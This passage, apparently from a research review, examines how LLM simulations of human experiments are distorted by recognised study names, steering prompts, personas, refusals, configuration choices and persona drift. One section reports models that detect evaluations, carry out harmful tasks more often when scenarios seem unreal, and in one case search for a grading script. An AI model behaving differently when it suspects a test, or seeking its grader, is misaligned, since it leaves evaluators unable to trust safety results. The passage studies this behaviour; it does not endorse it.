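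A third redesign made little difference, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate one. In a simulation of how friendship networks grow, newcomers originally saw how many friends each member had, a strong hint at the theory that popular people attract more friends. When the team hid the numbers and let newcomers chat with the members instead, the network still took a similar shape, in which a few members had very many friends.

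These reproductions show that some published effects depend on how much the prompt spells out. They don't show that recognition is the reason, partly because the models that named the experiments (the six from 2026) were different from those that produced the behaviour (Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o-mini). The team gives no recognition rate for those two, and the only sign that either recognised its experiment is that the Llama agents often mentioned Heider.

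### Recall without recognition

A model can also produce a known result without identifying the experiment. If its training data contains the experiment or its result, which researchers call contamination, the model may continue the prompt with whatever usually follows it in the training text. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a test of contamination in benchmark questions. Researchers hid one of the answer options, and GPT-4 supplied the missing text word for word 57% of the time, which would be very unlikely unless the questions were in its training data.

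Suspected contamination is hard to prove in a behavioural experiment. In 2025, Barrie and Törnberg criticised a study of how groups of language models settle on shared conventions. They argued that such behaviour is "observationally equivalent" to leaked data, meaning that the transcripts would look the same whether the models developed the behaviour during the interaction or learned it from the training text. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), the original researchers agree that contamination is an important problem for this kind of work but deny that it explains their results.

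To resolve such a dispute, researchers need a version of the experiment that the model is unlikely to have seen. They can then compare its behaviour on familiar and unfamiliar material, which more runs of the same well-known game would not allow.

### What happens when the prompt names the experiment

Bose (2026) made this comparison in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* by running four versions of classic psychology experiments, in a set of tests called PsyAgentBench. The prompt either named the experiment or presented it as a routine task, which Bose calls the blind condition. The task was either the textbook one or one with the same structure but invented content.

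In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, participants had to say which of three lines matched a reference line after several people working for the experimenter had all given the same wrong answer. People in such experiments go along with the group about 37% of the time. In PsyAgentBench's version, five scripted agents give the same wrong answer before the model replies. The named prompt presents the task as a replication of the Asch conformity experiment, while the blind prompt presents it as a group task. In the invented version, the model matches strings of symbols instead of lines.

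The table shows results for four effects in gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, when the prompt assigned no persona. The human figures are Bose's summaries of earlier research.

| Effect | People | Textbook task, blind | Textbook task, named | Invented task, blind | Invented task, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity: answers that follow the group | 37% | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 39.2% |
| Framing: gap in safe choices between two wordings | 50 points | 2 points | 62 points | 2 points | 79 points |
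| Anchoring: 0 if the model ignores the number, 1 if it follows it fully | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| Sunk cost: extra decisions to continue after an investment | 35 points | 0 points | 0 points | 0 points | 0 points |

Naming the Asch experiment raised conformity on the textbook task from 0% to 83.3%, more than twice the human rate. In transcripts where the model conformed, it stated the correct answer to the line question and then went with the group. Two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, followed the group in less than 1% of trials in every version, including when the experiment was named.

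The framing effect also depended on whether the experiment was named. In this experiment, people choose between a certain outcome and a gamble that is equally good on average. They tend to choose the certain outcome when the wording describes lives saved, and the gamble when it describes lives lost. Without the name, gpt-oss-120B chose the certain outcome almost every time under both wordings. With the name, on the textbook task, it chose the certain outcome in 99.4% of trials that described lives saved and 37.5% of trials that described lives lost.

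Anchoring is the pull of an arbitrary number on a later estimate. Here the name made almost no difference, but the content mattered a great deal. The model ignored the number on general-knowledge questions and gave the answer it had learned, but it followed the number almost completely on questions about invented commodities. Bose points out that following the number may be sensible in that case, because it was the only information the model had. People usually rely partly on the number, even when they know a little about the subject.

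No version produced a sunk cost effect, the tendency to continue with a failing project because of what one has already spent on it. The scenarios stated that the project had poor prospects and that stopping would be cheaper, which may have made the right choice too easy. Even so, if the model acted out any experiment it could name, naming this one should have produced the effect.

In the fifth experiment, on favouring one's own group when the groups are arbitrary, the model often refused to divide points between the groups. Naming the experiment raised refusals from 14.4% to 23.8% when the groups came from the original study, but lowered them from 19.4% to 10.0% when the groups were openly fictional. Naming an experiment can therefore change which trials produce an answer, and the answered trials with and without the name are then no longer equivalent.

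### Why the name might matter

Bose considers several explanations for the effect of the name. The name may help the model recognise the experiment and act as a participant is supposed to. It may lead the model to reproduce memorised results. Or it may work as an instruction, since a model that reads "conformity experiment" could take "conformity" as a hint to conform.

Memory of the exact textbook result can't explain the framing effect in gpt-oss-120B, because the effect was larger with invented content. It better explains one Llama result. When the prompt also told Llama 3.3 70B to be agreeable, the model conformed in 46.2% of trials on the named textbook task but only 3.8% on the invented symbol task. This comparison is imperfect because the invented task may have been harder for the Llama models, which sometimes got it wrong even with no group present.

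A model may also have learned that framing experiments produce a gap between two wordings, and it could apply that pattern to any content. This more general kind of memory is harder to rule out, because invented material only protects against the recall of particular details.

Bose proposes separating recognition from instruction following by giving the model a false name for the experiment, but he has not yet run this test. For example, the prompt could describe the Asch task as an anchoring study. If the model still follows the group, being told that it was in an experiment was enough for it to identify the real one. If it stops conforming, the particular name was responsible for the conformity. Another version could mention only "a replication of Asch", which identifies the experiment without using the word "conformity".

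*The PIMMUR Principles* also suggests testing models trained only on historical text. One such model, Talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on text written up to about 1930, two decades before Asch's experiments. If Talkie conformed, it could not be recalling Asch. A failure to conform would be harder to interpret, since a small model may be too weak to follow the task.

One of Bose's results is relevant to the PIMMUR team's worry that a recognisable design spoils an experiment. The blind textbook version kept the structure of Asch's experiment, which is among the best known in psychology, but all three models ignored the group. They may not have recognised the task, or may have recognised it without acting on it, but familiar material alone did not produce the well-known result in this case.

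These findings need replication before anyone generalises from them. Bose worked alone and tested four of the five effects only on gpt-oss-120B. The textbook and invented versions of the framing experiment each used a single scenario, so the larger effect with invented content may come from the particular scenario used. The conformity result is more reliable, because the difference between 0% and 83.3% is far too large to be chance with 120 trials in each condition. It shows that one phrase can produce an entire effect in one model.

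People's behaviour is much harder to change. In the studies of demand effects in human participants, stating the hypothesis usually changed behaviour little or not at all. Those studies used different tasks, so the effect sizes are not directly comparable, and the Llama models' behaviour changed as little as most people's. Researchers can test a given model by running the experiment with and without its name, which takes little effort and would reveal an effect as large as the one in gpt-oss-120B.

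### When the model itself is under test

Researchers who study models in their own right face a similar problem called evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A developer may test whether a model will help with a dangerous request, but the test is useful only if the model would respond the same way to a real user.

Wang, Wu and colleagues cite two 2025 studies (Needham et al.; Nguyen et al.) as evidence that advanced models can detect when they are being evaluated and infer what the test is for. According to Bose's summary of earlier work, models refuse more often when a prompt looks like an audit and comply more often when it looks hypothetical. They carried out harmful tasks up to twice as often when they recognised the situation as unreal. A safety test can therefore make a model look safer or less safe than it is.

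There is also evidence that models bring up being tested without being asked, which the PIMMUR test could not show. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment* (2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI examined the written reasoning of an experimental model at two points in its training. At the earlier point, 2.0% of test runs contained explicit discussion of being evaluated. After further reinforcement learning to improve the model's abilities, 20.6% did, although nobody had trained it to think about evaluation. In some runs it speculated about what the scoring would reward, and in one environment it searched for the grading script.

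These tests all resembled evaluations, so they can't show how often the model would suspect a test during ordinary use. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning, and a remark about being tested doesn't prove that the suspicion changed the outcome. To find out whether it did, researchers have to vary the cues that suggest a test while keeping the request the same.

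### Should researchers hide the design from the model?

*The PIMMUR Principles* applies to models the usual rule that human subjects should not know the hypothesis, the design or how the researcher will evaluate the results. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, argue that hiding the design can ruin an experiment with simulated participants.

The price an experimenter shows a real shopper can't change her past, such as what she paid last week, but a model fills in a simulated shopper's past and may base it partly on the price in the prompt.

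Gui and Toubia had GPT-4o-mini play a customer and fill in missing details about the situation, using 40 supermarket products at 11 prices, from zero to twice the normal price. When the current price was higher, the model also gave higher prices for the customer's last purchase and for a competing product, and a later expiry date. These guesses are reasonable, since such things may well go together in real shops, but they are a problem in an experiment because the customers who see high prices differ from the others in more than the price.

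The model's simulated customers also behaved implausibly, buying more as the price rose from very low levels and then less as it rose further. Among about 1,000 people who answered similar questions, purchases fell as the price rose.

Trying to fix this by stating the missing details created a new problem. When the prompt gave a competing product's price, the simulated customers bought Coca-Cola if it cost the same or less and never bought it if it cost more. Real shoppers often don't check the other price, or they care about other things. In a further test, Gui and Toubia gradually increased the facts given about each customer from 14 to 30, and the model's predictions improved at first and then got worse.

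Gui and Toubia explain the problem by noting that a blind prompt can be read as either of two questions. The first is what a customer does when an experimenter sets the price, written in causal notation as P(purchase | do(price)). The second is what a customer does when the price happens to be at that level, written P(purchase | price). In the second case, the price carries information about the shop, the season and the competition. The two questions have different answers, so even a perfect model can't answer both correctly from the same prompt.

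They therefore told the model that the price was drawn at random from a stated range. In the November 2025 version of their paper, this reduced the error in every GPT model they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. For GPT-4o-mini, the average gap between predicted and actual purchase rates fell from 53 to 40 percentage points, so its predictions were still poor. Training the model on people's answers about other kinds of products reduced the gap much further, to 13 points with blind prompts and to 11 when both the training and the test prompts disclosed the randomisation.

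However, the new prompt changed the model's role as well as disclosing the design. The blind prompt described the model as a customer, while the new one described it as an expert in predicting customer behaviour and added that the customer did not know about the randomisation. The improvement may come from the disclosure, the change of role or both. Under the new prompt, the model was predicting what an uninformed subject would do rather than acting as a subject who knew the design.

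The choice of experiment also makes the PIMMUR team's objection hard to rule out. The prompt did not state a hypothesis, but a price drawn at random from a range suggests that the study is about how price affects demand. Economics textbooks teach that people buy less when prices rise, and the human participants did. A model that only reproduced the textbook result would therefore also have come closer to the human data.

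A better test would vary the role, the disclosure of the randomisation and the disclosure of the hypothesis separately, and compare the model's answers in each version with people's. The human data should be newer than the model's training text and include experiments in which people did not do what theory predicts. If Gui and Toubia are right, disclosing the randomisation will bring the model's answers closer to the human results even when the role stays the same, and the model will stop inventing a different past for each price. If the PIMMUR team is right, disclosure will move the answers towards what theory predicts, and therefore away from the human results in experiments where people did something else.

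## How much of the result does the researcher's prompt dictate?

If the researcher asks for the expected result in the prompt, a model can produce it without recognising the experiment. In the charity experiment, the researcher has to set up the situation by telling the simulated participant that a letter has arrived, giving its text and asking for a decision. A researcher who adds "Stories about children move you deeply" is also telling the participant how to respond to the treatment. Donations will probably rise, but that shows only that the model can follow an instruction.

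Researchers often prompt simulated people to have a certain bias because real people have it and the simulation is meant to be realistic. But if the prompt tells them to be biased, the simulation can't provide evidence that the bias arises by itself.

### How many prompts steer the model?

*The PIMMUR Principles* checks for steering in its audit of simulated societies. A line in the prompt counts as steering if the simulation would still run without it but the reported effect would plausibly disappear. In a rumour study, "demonstrate confirmation bias" is steering, while "interact with your neighbours" is part of the procedure because nothing would happen without it.

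The team gave six 2026 models the prompts and the goal of each study and asked whether the prompts pushed towards that goal. The models flagged 50.6% of them on average, but their rates varied widely. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 72% and Gemini 3.7 Flash only 27%.

To check the models' verdicts, the team compared them with human verdicts on 33 simulations, using a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

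Kappa is 1 when two judges always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. The six models averaged 0.49, ranging from 0.24 for Gemini to 0.61 for Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8. If a model and a person each flagged half of the prompts, they would agree on half by chance, and a kappa of 0.49 would mean they agreed on about 75%. This moderate agreement is enough to show that steering is common, but not to determine its rate precisely.

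The models were generally stricter than the human judges. They often flagged personality traits, which the judges accepted as a way to vary the population, even though the models' instructions allowed personas. The models also flagged 79% of prompts for hidden-role games such as Werewolf, where some players probably have to be told to deceive others because the rules require it. These false alarms suggest that 50.6% is too high. But the check covers only studies with public prompts, and the team suspects that the unpublished ones are worse. A flag is only a suspicion, which researchers can test by deleting the flagged line and rerunning the simulation.

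### What happens without the instruction?

The PIMMUR team did this for *From Skepticism to Acceptance* (2024), a simulation of how fake news spreads. Thirty agents with different ages and personalities ran on GPT-3.5, and two of them started with a false story. In each of 20 rounds, every agent talked to three others, updated its memory of what it had heard and recorded whether it believed the story. The original prompt included the line "As humans often exhibit confirmation bias, you should demonstrate a similar tendency," followed by an explanation that this meant favouring information that fits one's existing beliefs.

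When the prompt included the line, 56.1% of the agents believed the story at the end, compared with 32.8% when it didn't. The team also reworded both prompts, in case any change of wording would have had a similar effect, and still found a gap of 16 points. The size of the drop is uncertain because the results varied widely and came from only six news stories, with three runs of each.

Taken literally, the instruction to favour information that confirms one's beliefs should have made doubters doubt the story more. But agents repeated the instruction word for word in their reasoning and then endorsed the story, perhaps because they took it as a cue to play gullible people. The team also tried the opposite instruction, to favour information that contradicts one's beliefs. Agents given neither instruction behaved more like the agents given this opposite one than like those given the original.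 Researchers therefore can't predict a steering instruction's effect from its wording alone.

A third of the agents believed the story even without the instruction, so the instruction did not create the whole effect. But removing it does not make the simulation more human. The neutral agents often asked for independent verification and drew on facts from their training. When the story was a scientific falsehood, for example about hurricanes at the equator, nearly every run ended with all agents rejecting it within five rounds. Many real readers don't know enough about hurricanes to do that. The neutral version shows how GPT-3.5 behaves when it isn't told to be biased, and only a comparison with human data could show whether people behave the same way.

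In the telephone game, the instruction weakened an effect instead of strengthening it. Fifteen agents pass a message along a chain, each in its own words. The original prompt, from *Exploring Prosocial Irrationality for LLM Agents* (2025), included the instruction to do this "as accurately as possible". The team deleted that phrase and ran 100 chains of each version on GPT-3.5, using 20 texts. A program scored how well each message preserved the meaning, up to a maximum of 1.

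Without the four words, the meaning decayed faster. The reported difference is 0.011, apparently for each step in the chain, which would add up to roughly 0.15 by the end. The team also told a third set of agents to be as inaccurate as possible. The estimated difference between these chains and the ones without an instruction was 0.044, four times as large as the first, but it was not statistically significant. The test was too imprecise to tell whether the two kinds of chain differ.

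Asking agents for accuracy can be reasonable, since people who play the game usually try to repeat what they heard. If the researchers in a human study told their participants to be accurate, a simulation of that study should include the same instruction. But researchers who give the instruction only to the agents should not present the agents' accuracy as a discovery.

The simulation of friendship networks by De Marzo, Pietronero and Garcia (2023) held up better when the team hid members' numbers of friends from newcomers. In both versions, among the more popular members, the number with k friends fell roughly in proportion to k^−α. In the original, α was 1.90, so members with ten times as many friends were about 79 times rarer. In the redesign, α was 2.13 and they were about 136 times rarer. The difference in α is not statistically significant, because its margin of error runs from −0.37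 to 0.84, which includes zero.

The redesign changed little, perhaps because the original prompt gave newcomers a fact about each member and never told them to prefer popular people. The redesign also removed the model's bias towards certain names, which the original researchers had to correct by repeatedly renaming the agents. Still, similar networks can have different causes, and newcomers in the redesign may have chosen people who seemed friendly.

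The team picked its five simulations because they broke its rules and had complete public code. The simulations show that one line can change a published result in either direction, but not how many other published results would change.

### When a persona settles the outcome

A persona can steer a model as strongly as a direct instruction. In the experiments on the effect of naming a study, Bose also varied one sentence describing the participant's character. The agreeable persona was warm, cooperative and keen on group harmony. The disagreeable one was "skeptical, independent-minded, and comfortable disagreeing with others". Other participants had no persona.

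One experiment tested reciprocity, the tendency to return favours. Another agent either did the participant an unrequested favour or didn't, and then made a burdensome request. The agreeable participants always agreed and the disagreeable ones almost never did, whether or not they had received the favour.

The effect of the favour is the agreement rate with it minus the rate without it. For the agreeable participants that is 100 − 100 = 0 points, and for the disagreeable ones it is about 0 − 0 = 0. These zeros are not evidence that favours have no effect on the model. Agreement can't rise above 100%, so the result would be zero even if the favour made the agreeable participants much more willing. The disagreeable persona rules out agreement, so the favour can't change the answer. A charity testing fundraising letters would have the same problem if it described every simulated donor as unable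 to refuse a good cause, because all the letters would appear equally effective.

Only the participants without a persona varied in their answers, and they gave no clear result either. In one version, they agreed 1.23 times as often after a favour as without one, and in another, 0.77 times as often.

A persona can also reverse an effect. When the prompt named the framing experiment, the disagreeable persona changed gpt-oss-120B's effect from 62 points to −32, so the model chose the certain outcome less often when the wording described lives saved than when it described deaths. On invented content, the effect went from 79 points to −46. When the prompt didn't name the study, the model chose the certain outcome almost every time without the persona and about half the time with it.

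That sentence doesn't mention risk or gambling, so a researcher who added it only to vary the participants would have no reason to expect this effect. It also eliminated conformity in all three models on Asch's task, which is less surprising because "comfortable disagreeing with others" practically describes the behaviour being tested. Bose therefore treats these results as effects of particular sentences, not as evidence about agreeable or disagreeable personalities. The same personas changed anchoring only slightly and never produced a sunk cost effect, so researchers can't correct for a persona with one general adjustment.

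### When refusals filter the sample

Some prompts change how often a model refuses to answer. In Bose's experiment on favouring one's own group, refusal rates of 10% to 24% occurred only among participants without a persona. With either persona, gpt-oss-120B refused to divide the points in at most 4.4% of trials.

Different refusal rates make the remaining answers hard to compare across conditions. Suppose that 24% of participants in one condition refuse, and the others give their own group 61 of every 100 points, a lead of 22 over the other group. If the refusers would have split the points evenly, the average lead across all participants would be about 17. If they would have given everything to their own group, it would be about 41. In a condition where only 2% refuse and the others have the same lead of 22, the range is only 22 to 24. Refusals alone could therefore produce a difference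 between two conditions, even if the treatment changed nobody's preferences. Medical researchers face the same problem when more patients drop out of one arm of a trial than the other.

The refusals are also easy to miss. Bose's software at first counted them as unreadable output, because it searched for phrases with straight apostrophes and the model wrote curly ones. Researchers need to count refusals separately for each condition, or they may discard the most important difference between conditions as a formatting error.

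### When may a prompt assign a trait?

Researchers can't avoid these problems simply by dropping personas, because a study of a population needs participants who differ from one another. Another of Bose's experiments tested for the false consensus effect, people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their preferences. Bose asked each simulated participant to estimate this share and compared the estimate with the actual share among the simulated participants. The participants mostly expressed the same preferences because they were repeated samples from one model, so estimates that would have been reasonable for a human population were 3.8 to 18.5 points too low, the opposite of the human error. Bose's remedy is to compare the estimates with an outside population. For simulated societies, the PIMMUR team requires varied profiles.

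Assigning a trait is also legitimate when the research question is about people who have it. The PIMMUR paper gives the example of a game in which players contribute to a public good. Making most agents very selfish would spoil a study of how people in general play, but it is the right design for studying how selfish people play.

A prompt may therefore describe who the participants are, what they know and what human participants would be told. It may also include a trait that the research question names. It may not prescribe the behaviour that the researcher will measure and present as a finding. The deletion test helps with doubtful lines. If the experiment would run just as well without a line and only the effect would be lost, the line is steering the result.

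Even a legitimate trait limits what the researcher can learn from the study. If agents described as selfish contribute little, the researcher has learned almost nothing, because the prompt implied that they would. The researcher can still learn whether a fine makes them contribute more, unless the persona keeps their contributions at zero regardless.

The fake-news study can serve as an example of how to rewrite a prompt. A shortened steering version might read:

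> You are Maria, a 52-year-old nurse. People show confirmation bias, so you should too. Read your friends' messages about the council and say whether you believe the story.

A neutral version replaces the order with an opinion for the bias to act on:

> You are Maria, a 52-year-old nurse. You are against the new bypass. Read your friends' messages about the council and write what you make of them.

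The researcher randomly gives half of the participants the opposite opinion of the bypass. Everyone then reads the same messages, which claim that the council hid a report on traffic noise. If opponents of the bypass believe the claim more often than supporters do, the model has favoured information that fits its assigned opinion, although the prompt didn't tell it to. The neutral version also ends with an open request, which the PIMMUR team recommends because a direct question about the behaviour under study can reveal the experiment's purpose.

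Prompt lines that steer the result are easier to find when the persona and the procedure are kept apart. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that turns a published study into a program and stores the settings for simulated participants separately. Researchers can change a persona while the procedure stays fixed, and can see the whole context each participant received. All twelve social scientists who tried the tool completed the process, which shows that researchers can use it but not that it makes simulations more accurate. Liu and colleagues do not offer simulated runs as a replacement for human evidence.

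### How ordinary choices can produce a wanted result

Even a researcher whose prompt doesn't steer the model has to make many choices, most of them defensible. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, measured how much such choices matter. In the study, 85 people had answered two questionnaires, one on whether people get what they deserve and one on gut feelings towards African-Americans and European-Americans. Cummins simulated the same people in 252 ways, combining nine models, several settings for temperature or reasoning effort, three amounts of demographic information and three ways of presenting the questions.

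Among the real people, scores on the two questionnaires had a weak positive correlation of 0.26. Across the 232 configurations that produced a usable estimate, the correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. Depending on the configuration, a researcher could have reported a strong positive correlation, none, or a negative one.

The most accurate configuration used GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1 and produced a correlation of 0.24. Changing only the temperature gave these results:

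| Temperature | Simulated correlation (0.26 in people) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.24 |
| 1.5 | −0.18 |

The human correlation is uncertain because it comes from only 85 people. When Cummins repeatedly split them into two random halves, the correlations in the halves typically differed by 0.24. The simulated correlations typically differed from the correlation in a human half by 0.26, only slightly more. But chance in the model's replies is unlikely to explain the spread between configurations, because the 31 usable configurations at temperature 0, where replies vary least, still covered the full range from −0.40 to 0.78.

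Cummins found a similar problem in a well-known result. Argyle and colleagues (2023) had used GPT-3 to predict Americans' answers to an election survey from their other answers. The relationships among the predicted answers resembled those in the real survey (a correlation of 0.72). Cummins repeated the task for 500 respondents with 66 configurations. Thirteen produced too little usable output, partly because models refused to guess people's age, gender or race. In the other 53, the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, so a team that had made other reasonable choices could have concluded that the method works poorly.

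This flexibility can lead even an honest researcher to the result she wants. Suppose she expects two attitudes to be linked, runs one configuration and finds nothing. She reasonably suspects that the temperature was too low, so she raises it, finds the link and stops. If the link had appeared the first time, she wouldn't have questioned the temperature. If each configuration had a 10% chance of showing the link by accident, and the attempts were independent, ten attempts would have a 65% chance of producing it at least once. Researchers who study people can also try one analysis after another, but they can't collect a new sample every few minutes, as researchers who study models can.

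Cummins advises researchers to decide in advance what the simulation must reproduce and which configurations they will try, and to report how the results vary across them. Researchers who have human data can use half of it to choose the best configuration and the other half to test it. On the two questionnaires, the chosen configuration missed the human correlation by only 0.003 in the first half but by 0.38 in the second. On the election survey, which had a larger sample, the match fell only from 0.88 to 0.80.

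A configuration that passes such a test may still fail on a different task. GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1.5, with full information about each person, performed best on the election survey but did worse than almost three quarters of the configurations on the link between the two questionnaires.

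## Does a model remain the same subject throughout a long conversation?

A model simulating a participant may gradually lose its assigned persona over a long conversation. For example, a participant who begins as a forgetful, restless student may be calm and organised by the fourteenth reply. Researchers call this persona drift, a term that also covers gradual departures from a model's default character. It hardly matters in experiments with one question per session, but it can spoil simulated interviews, lessons, negotiations and group discussions.

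### Why a persona might fade

An early study of drift, *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), tested LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model, in conversation with itself. It found significant drift within eight rounds, according to the summary in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026).

Li and colleagues suggested that the model attends less to the system prompt as the conversation grows. Before a model writes a word, each of its attention heads gives every earlier word a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and combines information from those words in proportion to their weights. Each new message adds words that take some of the total, so the system prompt's share tends to fall. The persona it describes then has less influence on the next word.

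If an attention head weighted all words equally, a 300-word persona description in the system prompt would get half of the head's attention after 300 words of conversation and 5% after 5,700. Real heads weight words unequally and can give the system prompt more weight, so its share may fall much more slowly.

To counteract the drift, Li and colleagues changed the attention weights directly. If the system prompt's share is π, their method raises it to π^k, where k is between 0 and 1, and shrinks the other weights so that the total is still 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%, and a share of 1% becomes 10%. The larger share still falls as the conversation grows, but proportionally more slowly. They report that this seems to be effective. That fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because strengthening an instruction could make a model follow it more closely whatever had caused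 the drift.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) describes later work that points the same way. Robinette and colleagues (2026) found that several kinds of model followed instructions less well as conversations grew longer. Patel and colleagues (2026) argued that attention in these models lacks executive control, the ability to focus harder on what matters as distractions build up. However, Dongre and colleagues (2025) reported that the divergence levels off, which one would not expect if the system prompt simply kept losing influence. They measured something different from persona drift, so the findings may not conflict.

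A decline over a long conversation may also have other causes. As the conversation continues, its topic changes, and the model's own earlier replies become examples for it to imitate. To separate these causes, researchers have to find out what declines and in which conversations.

### What fades and what stays the same

*Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared models' self-reports with how they came across. The study tested seven models, including GPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, using personas with low, moderate or high levels of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) symptoms and, in some sessions, no persona. ADHD has well-defined symptoms, and a persona with many of them is far enough from average that a drift towards the average would be noticeable.

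In the main experiment, the models held 1,370 conversations of 18 turns about a typical workday. Their conversation partner asked simple, open questions and gave no opinions. After turns 6, 12 and 18, the model filled in a 12-item ADHD questionnaire about itself. Three language models that had not seen the persona then rated the conversation so far using an observer version of the questionnaire. Scores on both versions range from 0 to 36.

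| Persona | Self-report, turn 6 | Self-report, turn 18 | Observers, turn 6 | Observers, turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9 | 15.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Low symptoms | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Moderate symptoms | 16.8 | 16.8 | 13.2 | 10.8 |
| High symptoms | 28.2 | 28.4 | 17.5 | 14.0 |

The self-reports barely changed, but the observers' rating of the strong persona fell by 3.5 points, a fifth of its starting value. It fell by 5.5 points for GPT 5.1 and 1.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With the moderate persona, the observers' rating fell by 4.7 points for GPT 5.1 and rose by 0.3 for Gemini 3 Pro.

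These figures may understate the change, because the observers rated all the text so far, not just the latest part. If their ratings were simple averages over the conversation, the last six turns alone would have scored about 11.4, 6 points below the first six. The observers may not have rated this way, though.

The fall may also have causes other than drift. The conversation may have moved to topics where symptoms are less likely to show, and the bland partner gave the model little to react to. The observers may also judge long texts differently from short ones, and their agreement fell from 0.83 at turn 6 to 0.69 at turn 18, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Five psychologists gave ratings very close to theirs, but only on 20 short accounts of a workday. The study also has no human comparison, and a person with ADHD who answers neutral questions about her job may also tell her most chaotic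 stories first.

### How much of the variation comes from drift?

Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues used a statistical model to divide the variation in scores among its sources:

score = μ + α(persona) + β(model) + γ(prompt) + δ(conversation) + τ(turn) + ε

Here μ is the average of all scores, and α is the amount that a persona adds or subtracts. β and γ are the corresponding amounts for the language model and for the wording of the prompt, which came in three versions with the same content. δ is the difference between conversations with identical settings, τ is a shift shared by all conversations at a given turn, and ε is whatever remains. The more a term varies, the larger its share of the total variance.

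| Source of variance | Self-reports | Observer ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | 90.8% | 80.3% |
| Language model | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| Prompt wording | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| Conversation | 5.5% | 5.7% |
| Turn | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| Remainder | 2.6% | 6.9% |

The persona's share is so large partly because the personas ranged from almost no symptoms to severe ones. With more similar personas, every other source would have had a larger share.

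The 1.3% attributed to the turn understates drift because τ has to be the same for every persona. The ratings of the two stronger personas fell while the others rose slightly, so the shared shift is smaller than the strong persona's decline. The equation has no term for changes that differ by persona, so some of the drift ends up in the remainder. Researchers who want to detect drift should look at each persona's scores over time.

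The researchers also ran 3,473 sessions in which the model wrote one account of a workday per session. Only about 7% of the variance came from differences between sessions with the same settings. A researcher can therefore expect much the same persona in each new session, at least at the beginning.

### What do a model's answers about itself describe?

In the single-account sessions, models without a persona gave themselves an average score of 14.7 on the questionnaire, close to the 18.5 reported by the moderate persona. Observers gave them 2.2, close to the low persona's 0.35. A researcher who used only the questionnaire would conclude that ordinary language models have moderate ADHD symptoms, while one who only read their texts would find almost none.

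Some gap between self-reports and observers' ratings is normal, because observers can't see symptoms such as inner restlessness. In people, too, the two agree only moderately. The strong persona also reported more symptoms (29.0) than observers found (20.0). But the gap was widest for models without a persona, which have no everyday experiences, such as losing keys or missing appointments, to report. Their self-reported score of 14.7 averages slightly above 1 per item on a scale from 0 to 3, and could come from a habit of choosing mild answers rather than from any trait of the model.

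That questionnaire score also stayed nearly constant for 18 turns, so a researcher can get the same result repeatedly without learning how the model behaves. Researchers who use questionnaires to study a model's personality have to check the answers against its behaviour.

Models with a persona can give stable answers more easily, because the persona is still in the context when the questionnaire arrives and the model can convert the description into numbers. One of the three prompt versions even stated the traits as ratings from 1 to 7. The questionnaire then tests whether the model can still use its instructions when asked about them, so researchers can't rely on it to check that the model stayed in character.

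The persona description still determined the stable answers after 18 turns, so drift is not simply forgetting. Weaker attention to the system prompt could still explain it. A question about losing things might draw the model's attention back to the matching line of the persona, while "What happened next?" would not.

### Which conversations cause drift?

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) drift from their default character, the helpful assistant that users normally meet. They measured this drift in the models' internal activations instead of their text.

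The researchers first had each model play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and answer the same 240 questions as each one. A judge model removed answers that didn't fit the character. The researchers averaged the model's internal numbers at a middle layer while it answered as each character, and did the same for its answers as the default assistant. They then subtracted the average for the characters from the average for the default assistant. They call the resulting direction in the model's internal space the Assistant Axis. To place a new reply on it, they multiply the reply's internal numbers by the corresponding numbers of the axis and add up the products. The higher the total, the closer the model is to its default state and the further it is from playing a character.

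When the researchers pushed the models' internal numbers away from the assistant end of the axis, the models took on roles more completely. Qwen, told to act as a debugger and asked its name, normally introduced itself as Qwen. After the push, it claimed to be Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience.

To measure drift, three other models played users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each kind of topic. The tested models stayed close to their default state during coding and writing tasks, but moved away from it when users talked about emotional problems, as they might with a therapist, or pressed the model about its own nature. This happened in all three tested models and with all three simulated users.

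The content of a user's latest message predicted much of the next reply's position on the axis (R² between 0.53 and 0.77, where 1 is perfect prediction) but little of the change from the previous reply (R² of 0.10). Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mainly on the latest message rather than on its previous position. If so, much of what looks like gradual deterioration is the model responding to a change in the conversation's content, and a practical question might immediately return it to its earlier position. Inserting such questions at random points would test this.

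Weakening attention to the system prompt can't have caused this drift, because the tested models had no system prompt. It may still add to drift when the prompt assigns a persona. Conversation length alone doesn't explain the results either, because the coding conversations had the same 15-turn limit.

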